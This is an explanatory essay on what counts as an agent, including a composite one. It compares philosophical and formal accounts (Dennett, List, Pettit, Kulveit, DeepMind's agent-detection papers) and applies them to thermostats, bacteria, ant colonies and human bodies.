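# What counts as an agent when it is made of parts: humans, corporations, states and general AI

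## What makes something an agent, and what makes an agent composite

An agent, in the broad sense common to philosophy, economics, biology and computer science, is a system whose behaviour we can explain by its goals and its beliefs about the world. We can explain why a woman walks to the kitchen by saying that she wants tea and thinks there is some in the cupboard, but we can't explain a stone rolling downhill this way. This kind of explanation also seems to work for firms and states, which have people among their parts. Economists model firms as pursuing profit, and political scientists model states as rivals with strategies. An agent with other agents among its parts is a composite agent, and the agents inside it are its subagents.

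A person has goals but is made of atoms, which have none, so agency must arise at some level of organization above the atom. A company is made of people, along with buildings, contracts and software. Either agency arises again at this level and the company has goals of its own, or talk about what the company wants is shorthand for what its managers and owners want. Which is true depends on what something needs to count as an agent, and the main accounts differ on this.

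### One robot under three accounts

The differences are easy to see in a small robot that the philosopher Philip Pettit (2023) describes in *Five elements of group agency*. Its only task is to keep the objects on a table upright. Its receptors scan the table top for glasses, cups and bottles. When one is lying on its side, the robot rolls to it, grips it and levers it up, adjusting its movements to the object's size, shape, distance and direction.

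Computer scientists define agents most broadly. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the philosopher Christian List, quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which describes AI as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an agent even more broadly, as something that acts in an environment. In the first edition, the examples in the section *Agents* included a dog, a lamp, the wind and gravity. The second edition's list, in *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, dropped wind and gravity and added a corporation. The third edition's list, in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), included thermostats, airplanes, companies and countries, though a few lines later the section still describes wind and rain eroding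 a landscape as agents of a sort.

The robot meets this definition because it has sensors and can affect the table through its actuators, the wheels and gripper. (Strictly, it controls only the command it sends to the gripper, which may slip.) A definition this wide suits an engineer who wants one word for everything she might build, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a company is an agent, because an avalanche would also qualify. Poole and Mackworth also had a narrower notion, the "purposive" agent, which prefers some states of the world to others and acts to reach the ones it prefers. They treat being purposive as a modelling assumption, so a dog may be purposive for some applications and needn't be for others.

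The philosopher Daniel Dennett made that modelling choice the test of agency. He distinguished three stances towards a system. An observer taking the physical stance would predict the robot's behaviour by working out voltages, masses and friction. An observer taking the design stance assumes that the parts function as the manufacturer intended, and uses the manual to predict which wheel will turn when a given receptor fires. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the robot as wanting everything upright and as having noticed a bottle on its side at the far end of the table, and predicts that it will go there. This last prediction takes only one sentence to state, and it would still hold if the robot had legs instead of wheels.

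For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system, and it doesn't have to meet any other condition. List points out that the solar system and a volcano fail this test because physics works better for predicting them. In Daniel Filan's 2024 podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, an AI researcher, said that a system is an agent if its description from the intentional stance is short and efficient. "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words, while a physical description of the cat would be enormous. On this version, agency presumably comes in degrees, because descriptions can be more or less compact. It also seems to depend on the observer, because one with unlimited computing power could predict a robot from its circuits and would gain nothing from describing what it wants.

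List avoids that dependence by looking inside. Building on his earlier book with Pettit, he gives three conditions that an agent must meet:

- it has representational states, which depict how things are;
- it has motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be;
- it has the capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

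In the robot, a memory entry for "bottle, on its side, far left" is a representational state, and the stored requirement that objects stand upright is a motivational state. The wheels, the gripper and the program that drives them give the robot the capacity to act. List takes observers' ability to interpret the robot as an agent as good evidence that it meets the conditions for agency, while Dennett thinks meeting them consists only in being interpretable in this way.

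Filan distinguishes the two kinds of state by direction of fit, the traditional idea that a belief should change when it disagrees with the world, while the world should change when it disagrees with a desire. Beliefs and desires need not sit in separate components. Kulveit draws on active inference, a neuroscience theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and uses the same machinery to act. Some of those predictions never update. For example, the brain's prediction of body temperature stays fixed even when the body is cold, so the person has to act to warm up. A prediction that no evidence can revise functions as a goal. The motivational condition therefore requires a state that plays a certain role, and quite different mechanisms can fill that role.

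The difference between Dennett's and List's accounts can change what counts as an agent. Suppose a hidden person steers the robot by radio, so skilfully that it sets every fallen bottle upright. We can still predict every movement by attributing desires to the robot. But the states that produce those movements are in the operator's head, so on List's conditions the robot is a tool and the operator is the agent. A defender of Dennett could reasonably answer that we should interpret the robot and operator together, but that requires a way to tell where one system ends and the next begins. For a company with contractors, a parent firm and one dominant shareholder, that boundary may itself be in dispute.

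Pettit also requires flexibility. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but he thinks it implausible to call it an agent. An agent has to keep pursuing its goal across circumstances that vary more than the angle of the sun, and to do so by forming representations of those circumstances. It may sometimes fail, as when odd lighting misleads the robot about where a glass is, or the robot knocks a glass off the edge while trying to right it. Pettit leaves it to intuition how much variation is enough, so his account gives agency no precise lower boundary.

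### When agents add up to an agent

Neither Dennett's nor List's definition of an agent specifies what it must be made of, so a group of people can qualify. List argues that some groups do, because social scientists cannot explain what certain organised collectives do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. If a scientific explanation requires a property, that is a provisional reason to think the property is real, which is also why we accept electromagnetic fields. So there is a provisional reason to think that those collectives really are agents. The inference from explanatory need to reality is a respectable principle in the philosophy of science, but the claim that social scientists need to ascribe beliefs and goals is partly empirical and has to hold separately for each kind of group.

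Some collections of agents are not themselves agents. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are one example, because attributing a goal to the collection doesn't help explain anything. More surprisingly, List also excludes workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on a public good. They act together, perhaps with a shared intention, but List counts only the individuals as agents.

Pettit illustrates why with a group of people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. None of them can reach the child alone, so they form a chain and pull it out. The group has done something, but nothing about it settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what plan such helpful people would come up with. The group therefore lacks the flexibility an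 agent needs, as the sunflower does. A company or a church has procedures for making plans that outlast particular situations and members, so there is at least a rough fact about what it would do.

Pettit also distinguishes agents by what their parts are like. He regards an animal's cells as non-agents, which would make the animal an agent but not a composite one. Ants are agents and their colony acts like one, but each ant does its share more or less mechanically. People in a group have to take part intentionally, knowing roughly what they are contributing to, even if hunger or threats leave them no acceptable alternative.

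### Tools, simple agents and complex agents

*Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature*, an informal blog post from November 2025, uses a rougher scheme that sorts everything agent-like, including cells, ants and companies, into three kinds.

| Kind | Goals | What it may contain | Examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | None of its own, but a purpose that comes from design or from selection of comparable strength | Only other tools, all the way down to atoms | Hammers, bones, pens, ribosomes, spoons; viruses are marginal |
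| Simple agent | One fixed goal, which may come on top of keeping itself intact or may consist in just that | Tools, and sometimes other simple agents | Bacteria, thermostats, sea sponges, rice cookers; language models are marginal |
| Complex agent | Several goals on top of keeping itself intact, which it ranks, trades off and switches between | Tools and simple agents, and sometimes other complex agents | Humans, foxes, cats, corporations, nation-states |

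Self-preservation barely counts as a goal in this scheme, because anything we can observe has to hold together for a while. The post's author also claims that a general AI would have to be a complex agent.

The chain of parts must end in tools. If every agent contained a smaller agent, the series would never end, but a body has finitely many atoms, so it must. Some agents must therefore be made only of parts that are not agents. Mathematicians call a structure with no endless descent of this kind well-founded. The post's answer to the puzzle about atoms is thus that agency first appears where tools combine into something with a goal.

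The argument is sound, but it establishes only that some agents are made entirely of non-agents. It does not show that there are three kinds; the author chose that number to keep the scheme small. It also does not show that the non-agents at the bottom have purposes. Nobody designed or selected the iron atoms in a spoon, so strictly speaking the chain continues past the tools to plain matter.

A more awkward problem is that the scheme confuses how many goals a thing has with whether it contains other agents. A sea sponge is a mass of cells with, supposedly, one goal. If its cells are agents, as the post's treatment of bacteria suggests, then the sponge is both composite and simple. If Pettit's robot had a second goal, wiping up spills, and a rule for choosing between a fallen bottle and a puddle, it would weigh its goals and so ought to be a complex agent, but it would contain only motors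 and circuits. Either one of the circuits is a simple agent (perhaps so, if a thermostat is) or the rule about parts is too strict. In any case, "complex" and "composite" mean different things, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

The post leaves open how a complex agent decides when to switch from one goal to another. According to the post, shard theory, which describes a mind as a set of competing drives, seems to explain switches only after they happen. Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing gains between parties, gives each goal a share of the effort but doesn't determine when the agent switches. It is also unclear how the goals of the parts become the goals of the whole, since nothing about a white blood cell points towards wanting to read a book. The classification also depends on the viewpoint, since yeast pursues something on its own scale but is, to a brewer,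 a tool for turning sugar into alcohol.

The blogger credits the scheme's ideas to "JSW", but admits to writing without consulting notes or videos or checking with him, so the account "might be very wrong". JSW is very probably John S. Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. In his *Atoms to Agents Proto-Lectures*, about six hours of video, he talks Eli Tyre through how minds might have arisen from physics by way of chemistry and evolution. In *From Atoms To Agents*, johnswentworth (2023) began a written series on the subject that he says never came together. The outline published with the lectures has a part on the evolution of "simple agents" but doesn't divide things into tools, simple agents and complex agents, so the three kinds are best credited to the blog post. The two sources may also disagree about trade-offs. Wentworth lists consistent trade-offs, which work like implicit prices,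 among the steps by which simple agents evolve, whereas the blog post says the weighing of goals begins with complex agents. These claims could be compatible, since a bacterium could trade one resource against another in the service of a single goal. Wentworth, too, warns that much of his material is probably wrong. The scheme may still be useful, but it is a conjecture, without the supporting argument that Dennett, List and Pettit give for theirs.

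### Wholes of the same type as their parts

Jan Kulveit sees what the blogger calls the mystery of goal-aggregation as a missing piece of mathematics. In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the language model Claude, he describes what a theory of agents that contain agents would have to provide. His main requirement is that the theory represent agents at every level as the same type of object. If it represents an employee by beliefs and goals, it must represent the company by beliefs and goals too.

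His example of failure is a theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract". To see why it fails, let *A* be the set of all agents. A theory that meets the requirement has an operation *f* that combines several agents into another agent, so *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) also belongs to *A*. One can then apply *f* again, as when employees form departments, departments form a company, and companies form a trade association. In the voting theory, *f* returns a contract, which is not in *A*. A contract has no beliefs and cannot vote, so *f*(*f*(*a*₁, *a*₂), *f*(*a*₃, *a*₄)) is meaningless and the theory can describe only one level of composition.

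Kulveit thinks that social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, typically has this defect. This criticism is slightly too strong, since some voting rules return a ranking of the options, which is also what each voter started with. But a ranking is only part of an agent. It includes no beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes, and majority votes do not always produce a consistent ranking.

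He wants a theory that he calls scale-free, meaning that it does not limit real agents to one level, such as individual humans. Someone who believes that only individual humans are real agents will see no need for this requirement. It is a requirement for a formalism, and meeting it would not prove that any company is an agent.

Kulveit also wants the theory to be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels. His example in the interview with Filan is a cult. Its members seem to have lost some of their agency to the group, yet they say they approve of what they are doing. Their utility functions, the numbers that record how much they value each outcome, agree with whatever the cult wants, so a theory that looks for conflict by comparing utilities will find none. In a well-functioning family, by contrast, belonging to the group gives the members more power to act.

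Finally, Kulveit requires the objects to represent intentionality, meaning beliefs and goals. For example, the formalism should be able to express that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. Cartesian frames, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's formalism for dividing the world into an agent and its environment, don't meet this requirement because their objects have no goals. Game theory handles goals well, but mostly among agents on the same level, such as competing firms. The relation between a market and its traders comes closer, since each influences the other. Kulveit concludes that no existing formalism meets all his requirements.

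A reader who replied to Kulveit's post offered a toy model, "extremely simplistic" by the reader's own description, that makes one part of the problem exact. Say that a decision shows intent if there are some beliefs and some utility function under which it is the single best choice, the one with the highest expected utility. Two players each name heads, name tails or toss a fair coin. Suppose that both toss. Taken alone, each toss can show intent: a player who wants to match the other, and believes that the other will always name the opposite of whatever she names, never matches by naming a side and matches half the time by tossing. Now treat the pair as one decision-maker. Two tosses produce each of the four possible outcomes with probability ¼, so their expected utility is

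¼ [*u*(HH) + *u*(HT) + *u*(TH) + *u*(TT)].

The expected utility of tossing is an average over the possible outcomes, so it cannot exceed the utility of the best outcome, which the pair could have had for certain by naming it. Tossing is therefore never the single best joint choice under any utility function *u*, so the pair shows no intent, although both members do. If both name heads, the goal "two heads" explains the pair's choice.

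The same definition applies to both the player and the pair, which is the kind Kulveit asked for, and it shows that a group of agents is not automatically an agent. But it is far too broad. Any two strangers who each name a side count as having a joint intent, because one can always invent a goal that their two answers happen to serve best. Pettit's question about the beach party would exclude them, because nothing about the pair determines what it would do if the game changed.

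### Four questions for every case

Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory way to distinguish a real composite agent from several agents in one place, so he falls back on asking whether the intentional stance is useful. We can do a little better by asking four questions about each candidate and keeping the answers separate.

1. **Does treating it as goal-directed predict it well?** This is Dennett's test, and it needs a rival to beat: the circuit diagram for a machine, the separate motives of the members for a group. The table-top robot passes against anything except its own design documents, and even there the intentional description is shorter.

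2. **Does it have the states that agency requires?** Something in it must depict how things are, something must specify how they are to be, and it must act on both when circumstances change. The robot has all of this until somebody takes over by radio.

3. **Does it have several goals that it weighs?** Here the blog post draws its line between simple and complex agents. The robot has one goal, and would need something like the spills to cross over.

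4. **Are its goals distinct from those of its parts?** The robot's motors have no goals, so the answer is trivially yes. For a company it is anything but trivial. If all that the company pursues is what its managers and owners already pursue, agency has entered once, in the people. If the company reliably pursues something that one cannot read off from them, it has entered twice.

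## Thermostats, bacteria and ant colonies: where simple agents begin

A thermostat is about the simplest thing anyone seriously calls an agent. A common type contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends until it closes a switch that turns on the heater. Someone who calls this an agent can point to the curve of the strip, which tracks the temperature, and to the dial, which sets the target. These look like List's representational and motivational states. Someone who calls it a device can answer that the strip bends because metal contracts in the cold, so there is nothing left for a goal to explain. Two teams with members at the AI company DeepMind have proposed formal tests for such cases, and both tests have trouble with the thermostat.

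### A goal or a fixed rule

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison of stances into a calculation. An observer watches a system receive inputs and produce outputs, and compares two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a rule that maps what has happened so far to what the system does next. An agent explanation names a goal, works out which actions serve it best, and predicts that the system will mostly take them. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

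P(agent | behaviour) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d),

where *M*g is the probability that the agent explanations together gave to the observed outputs, and *M*d is the same for the device explanations. Each is a weighted average over many candidate goals or rules. In one version a rule that takes ℓ bits to write down gets weight 2^−ℓ, so a long rule has to predict much better than a short one to win.

A falling stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, counts as an agent, because its rule is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network can play at a high level by reacting to each position without searching ahead, so a purely reactive system can be an agent on this test.

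Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations were tables that gave a move for every combination of the last move and the kind of cell ahead. There are 24 combinations, which allow about 10¹⁴ tables. The agent explanations had only four goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability that each set of explanations assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower score means a higher probability.

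| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards magenta, then away to green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves, for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, at 92% |

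The gap of about 6.9 for the magenta balloon corresponds to odds of more than 900 to one. The case where the triangle changes course from magenta to green matters more for complex agents. Its agent score is 30.3 under a model that allows the goal to change. Under a model with one fixed goal, the score is 92.1 and the triangle looks like a device. An observer who assumes that every agent has a single goal can therefore mistake an agent with several goals for a device.

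Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" because the rule "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "make sure the temperature is close to the command". Watching it for longer doesn't settle whether it is an agent. Suppose the thermostat registers only "too cold" or "warm enough" and can only turn the heater on or off. That allows four rules, and the observer also considers four goals, with each rule and each goal given a weight of ¼. After a day, only one rule and the goal of holding the set temperature still fit what the thermostat has done. The probability of agency is then ¼ / (¼ + ¼) = ½, and it stays there. With sixteen equally weighted goals, it would settle at 1/5. The probability depends on the observer's list of goals as much as on the thermostat, which is consistent with the paper's description of it as subjective.

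### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. First, when a system has very few possible behaviours, as a thermostat does, its description is already short, and a goal can't make it much shorter. Second, the calculation considers only what a system actually does, so it can't distinguish a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe from something that wants to stop the water.

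"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing actions if those actions affected the world differently. A firm fits this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe doesn't fit, since it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

They show how one might test this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. Going right therefore wins the cheese with probability

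0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30. Now let the experimenter put the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. It should start going left. If the cheese stays on the right but the ice sends the mouse the wrong way three times in four, it should also go left, because that is now how to end up on the right. A further experiment separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, changes in the ice stop affecting its choice, so it cared about position only for the sake of the cheese.

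The experiment for the thermostat is to replace its heater with a cooler on the same switch. When the room gets cold, the switch closes and turns on the cooler, so the room gets colder and the switch stays closed. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would presumably have built the switch the other way round. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore does adapt, and this larger system counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

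This locates the adaptation in the designer, which seems right. But if that is enough to make the thermostat an agent, a hammer is an agent too. Toolmakers would have made different hammers if nails were as soft as butter, so a hammer together with its makers also passes the adaptation test. Yet *Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* counts only the thermostat as an agent. Unlike the hammer, the thermostat responds to the temperature from minute to minute, and the adaptation test doesn't capture this difference whether or not we include the makers.

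A slightly better thermostat could check after ten minutes whether the room has warmed up, and reverse its command if the room has cooled. It would then cope with the swapped heater by itself, but would still fail if someone moved its sensor into the fridge. It's probably more informative to say which changes a system can handle alone and which its maker has to handle for it than to give it a single pass or fail.

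### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, can find food even though it cannot steer towards it. It compares nutrient concentrations over time as it swims, because it is so short that the concentration hardly differs between its two ends.

The cell has several long filaments, called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run, for about a second. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

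Food changes how often the cell tumbles. Receptors in its membrane bind attractants such as the amino acid aspartate. When little aspartate is bound, the receptors keep the enzyme CheA active. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which diffuses to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. When more aspartate binds, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the current run tends to last longer.

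On its own this would make the cell run almost without stopping wherever food was plentiful. Other enzymes prevent that by slowly adding methyl groups to the receptors when CheA's activity is low and removing them when it is high, which brings the activity back to its usual level. Because the methyl groups lag behind the aspartate, they record the concentration a few seconds ago. The tumbling rate therefore depends on whether conditions have improved recently, and hardly at all on how good they are.

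That is enough to move the cell uphill. In a one-dimensional simplification, suppose that it swims at speed *v*, that after each tumble it is equally likely to go up or down the gradient, and that runs last *t*₁ seconds on average going up and *t*₂ going down. If tumbles take no time, its average speed up the gradient is

*v* (*t*₁ − *t*₂) / (*t*₁ + *t*₂).

With *v* = 20 micrometres per second, *t*₁ = 1.2 and *t*₂ = 1.0, this comes to about 1.8 micrometres, or nearly one body length, per second.

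The bacterium pursues something, but it is hard to say where the goal is. The methyl groups are a fair candidate for a representational state, since they track past concentrations, but no comparable state represents the goal of getting more aspartate. Aspartate attracts the cell because binding it makes CheA less active. If binding made CheA more active instead, the cell would drift away. The bacterium therefore has a goal if a goal can consist in how the parts are connected.

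The cell also makes trade-offs. Receptors for other nutrients, and for repellents, act on the same CheA, so a cell swimming towards one nutrient and away from another runs or tumbles according to the combined effect, without having to rank the two or switch between them. This favours Wentworth's view that simple agents make consistent trade-offs, and counts against the blog post's claim that only complex agents weigh one thing against another. One can describe everything the cell does here as seeking better surroundings.

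The two formal tests run into much the same trouble with the bacterium as with the thermostat. An agent that could steer would swim straight up the gradient. The bacterium constantly strays from that path, so a rule about tumbling would probably explain its movement better than a goal would. But if the observer knows that the bacterium can change direction only by tumbling, the goal and the rule make nearly the same predictions, and the bacterium is a borderline case like the thermostat. The adaptation test is also hard to apply. *E. coli* swims towards close chemical relatives of aspartate that it cannot use as food, and a single cell doesn't learn to ignore them. Natural selection could remove the attraction over many generations if it were harmful enough. The adaptation then happens in the process that made the bacterium, as it does for the thermostat, except that this process had no designer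 with a goal to pass on.

### Ants that change their minds and colonies that don't

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in small cavities, for instance in rock, and a colony has to move when its nest breaks. They prefer dark interiors and narrow entrances, so an experimenter can build two nests that are about equally good, one darker and the other with a narrower entrance. The experimenter can then add a decoy, a third nest that resembles one of the two but is worse. A consistent chooser should ignore the decoy, because it doesn't change which of the other two is better. Yet humans and other animals often shift towards the option the decoy resembles.

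Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment with 26 whole ant colonies. Without a decoy, the colonies split roughly equally between two nests, A and B. The researchers then added inferior nests as decoys, such as one like B but with an even brighter interior, which should have made B more popular, but the decoys had no effect.

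*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) compared isolated ants with intact colonies on the same choice. The lone ants switched their preference between the two good nests depending on which decoy they had experienced, while the colonies kept the same preference with or without a decoy. The ants' error was systematic, so the familiar explanation of group wisdom, that random errors cancel out, does not apply. If the decoy made every ant lean the same way, adding up their votes would have preserved the mistake.

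The colony seems to avoid it because few of its ants need to compare sites. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes workers leaving the damaged nest to explore. An ant that finds a site that meets her own threshold goes back and leads or carries a nestmate there. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, most of the colony moves in. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* argues that the colony's choice can be explained by ants that either accept a site or keep looking. Suppose a scout accepts either good nest six times in ten and the decoy once in twenty. Adding the decoy wastes some scouts' time, but it gives neither good nest an advantage. An ant alone may have to visit all three, and then the decoy can affect how she judges the other two. Ants can compare sites, as *How collective comparisons emerge without individual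 comparisons of the options* notes, but a model can reproduce the colony's choice without assuming that they do.

Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that single ants did better than colonies when the task was easy. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, modelled groups in which each recruit brings in more recruits. In their model, the strength of feedback that gives a group the best chance of finding the best option depends on how many options there are, so adding an option can change the group's preference. Nicolis and colleagues regard both "rational" and "irrational" choices as by-products of feedback. This weakens any argument that colonies must be agents because they choose consistently, though explaining how a preference arises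 doesn't show that there is no preference.

The colony has a better claim than the thermostat to goals distinct from those of its parts. It ranks the nests consistently, while a typical lone ant's ranking changes with the decoy. We can still derive the colony's choice from the ants' thresholds and interactions, though not from the thresholds alone. We can also predict the choice without simulating every scout, by assuming that the colony will take the better nest whatever else is on offer.

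Is the colony simple or complex? It can weigh several attributes at once. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* reports that colonies sometimes use a weighted additive strategy, which means scoring each nest by something like

*w*₁ × darkness + *w*₂ × narrowness of entrance

and taking the highest score. The weights can change too. Sasaki and Pratt later gave colonies a series of choices in which, as ASU News' *ASU scientists discover that ants, like humans, can change their priorities* describes, the nests in one treatment differed in their entrances. Then they offered nests that were better in one respect and worse in the other. Scientific American's *How is Past Experience Biasing Our Decision-Making?* compares the result to people weighing the features of two cars in the light of experience. A colony that reweights its criteria after experience comes closer to passing the adaptation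 test than a thermostat or a single bacterium, because the change happens within the colony's own lifetime.

Still, darkness and a narrow entrance are both features of a good nest, and finding a good nest is a single goal. When choosing a nest, the colony looks like a simple agent with a sophisticated way of scoring options. But it also forages, raises young and defends itself, and it has to divide workers among these tasks, so overall it is probably a complex agent. The nest experiments don't show this, because they never made the colony choose between a nest and something else.

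### The yeast, the river and the observer

The verdicts so far have depended on which goals the observer considers and whether the designer counts as part of the system. The brewer's yeast, which is both agent and tool, raises a broader form of this worry. *Atoms to Agents As Filtered Through Some Tame Research-Creature* adds the harder example of a river, which could count as an agent that wants to reach the sea as fast as possible and batters the dams people put in its way.

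The yeast is the easier case, because a thing can have goals whether or not someone uses it as a tool. A sheepdog has goals of its own and is still useful to a shepherd. Yeast cells take in sugar whatever the brewer intends. If "tool" covers everything that people use, then something can be both a tool and an agent.

We can describe a river as trying to reach the sea or as flowing downhill under gravity, and these descriptions sometimes lead to different predictions. Suppose a river backs up behind a dam in a valley with two gaps, a lower one leading to a closed basin and a slightly higher one leading to the sea. A system trying to reach the sea would use the higher gap if it could, but the water spills through the lower one and ends up in a lake. Gravity explains both this river and the rivers that do reach the coast. Assuming a goal gives the right prediction only when it happens to match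 the one from gravity, so the goal adds nothing to the explanation.

Physicists and philosophers of physics disagree about how far agency is a matter of description. *Agency in Physics* (2020) holds that calling something an agent means leaving some of its physical links out of the description. For example, a textbook may describe an agent compressing a gas without giving the causes of the push, which could come from a hand on a piston or from wind driving air down a mountain. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) sets a low requirement for agency: the system must build a model of its surroundings and use it in later interactions. That rules out a number of physical systems, presumably including rivers.

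Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system counts as an agent always depends on a frame of reference. They start from four widely used conditions for agency and claim that applying each one requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

- **A boundary.** The agent has to be separate from its surroundings. But a person feeling her way with a stick may or may not include the stick, an example they take from the physicist Niels Bohr.
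- **A source of action.** The agent has to originate what it does, unlike a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. On Kenton and colleagues' method, this depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues say so themselves: if the model omits a real decision, the procedure may label its effects as decisions.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Since any behaviour at all maximises a constant utility, observers need some further principle to dismiss such goals.
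- **Adaptation.** A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, which looks adaptive. It also applies the same rule all along, which doesn't.

If each condition depends on a choice, so does their combination. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with agency possible only in systems capable of the highest. But measuring what a system processes requires first deciding where the system ends, so the boundary problem remains. Dependence on a frame also doesn't make something subjective. It is an objective fact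 that a train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving fast relative to the track. Similarly, it is an objective fact that the thermostat, considered without its designers, fails to adapt to a swapped heater.

A better reply is to question Abel and colleagues' description of the choice of frame as "arbitrary". Their examples show that observers have to choose, but not that every choice is equally good. They leave open how to select a frame, and mention predictive power as one possible principle. Describing a river as longing for the sea does badly by that standard.

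Some classifications also stay the same across many frames. Kenton and colleagues' method classifies humans as agents without including whatever made them, because an experimenter can tell people that their actions have new consequences, and they usually change what they do when told.

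## The human being: one agent made of cells and competing goals

Humans are the standard example of an agent, and every account so far counts them as one. It is less obvious whether a human is also a composite agent. One possible reason to think so is that the body consists of some thirty trillion cells, each of which feeds and maintains itself. Another is that the mind contains conflicting wishes, which some theorists attribute to smaller agents inside it. These reasons are independent, because a person with a perfectly unified mind would still have a body made of cells, and the conflicting parts of a divided mind needn't correspond to particular cells.

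### Goals that no cell has

The developmental biologist Michael Levin argues in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) that cells joined into a body pursue goals that no single cell could have. By a goal he means roughly a set point, which is a state that a feedback system keeps moving towards despite disturbances. For example, if experimenters disturb a tadpole so that its eyes and jaws are in the wrong places, these organs move along unusual paths as it develops into a frog, and stop once the face is more or less normal. A fixed programme of movements would have moved them to other wrong places. The layout of a face also can't be defined at the scale of one cell, so whatever specifies it must involve many cells.

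Levin thinks that cells achieve this largely by sharing electrical signals. Gap junctions, small channels between neighbouring cells, let ions and small molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell into the next. Connected cells therefore influence each other's voltages, and the resulting pattern affects which genes they switch on. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* compares the connection to a regulated fusion of the cells. Nothing marks a signal that enters through a gap junction as foreign, unlike a hormone, which arrives at the cell's surface. Levin hypothesises that cells therefore can't keep their memories apart, and so come to act as one larger self.

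*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* describes how his group temporarily closed the channels in *Girardia dorotocephala*, a flatworm that can regrow its head. They cut worms between the pharynx (the feeding tube in the middle of the body) and the tail, which left headless fragments. They soaked the fragments in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, at a dose too low to poison the worm. They then washed the fragments in plain water, and after a few hours they could no longer detect the drug. Some fragments grew heads shaped like those of other flatworm species, and which species a head resembled seemed to be random. Octanol doesn't change the worm's DNA, so the same genome had produced several kinds of head. Over the following weeks, the worms remodelled these heads back to their own species' shape.

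*Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reviews a related experiment with a more lasting effect on another flatworm, *Dugesia japonica*. A brief blockade produced worms with two heads. When the experimenters cut these worms again in plain water, long after the drug had gone, the pieces also grew into two-headed worms.

Levin reads this as a stored target that an experimenter can rewrite, much as one turns the dial of a thermostat. The results show that the DNA sequence alone doesn't determine what the worm builds. But the two-headed worms are weaker evidence for a plan of the whole body than they seem. The middle piece of such a worm had a head on either side, so a local rule such as "regrow whatever used to be on this side" would also give it two heads. The odd-shaped heads that changed back are harder to explain with a local rule, because those worms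 had nothing missing to regrow. Even so, a thermostat also returns a room to a set point. When the body builds its anatomy, it is an agent in the same undemanding sense, though its set point is far more complex.

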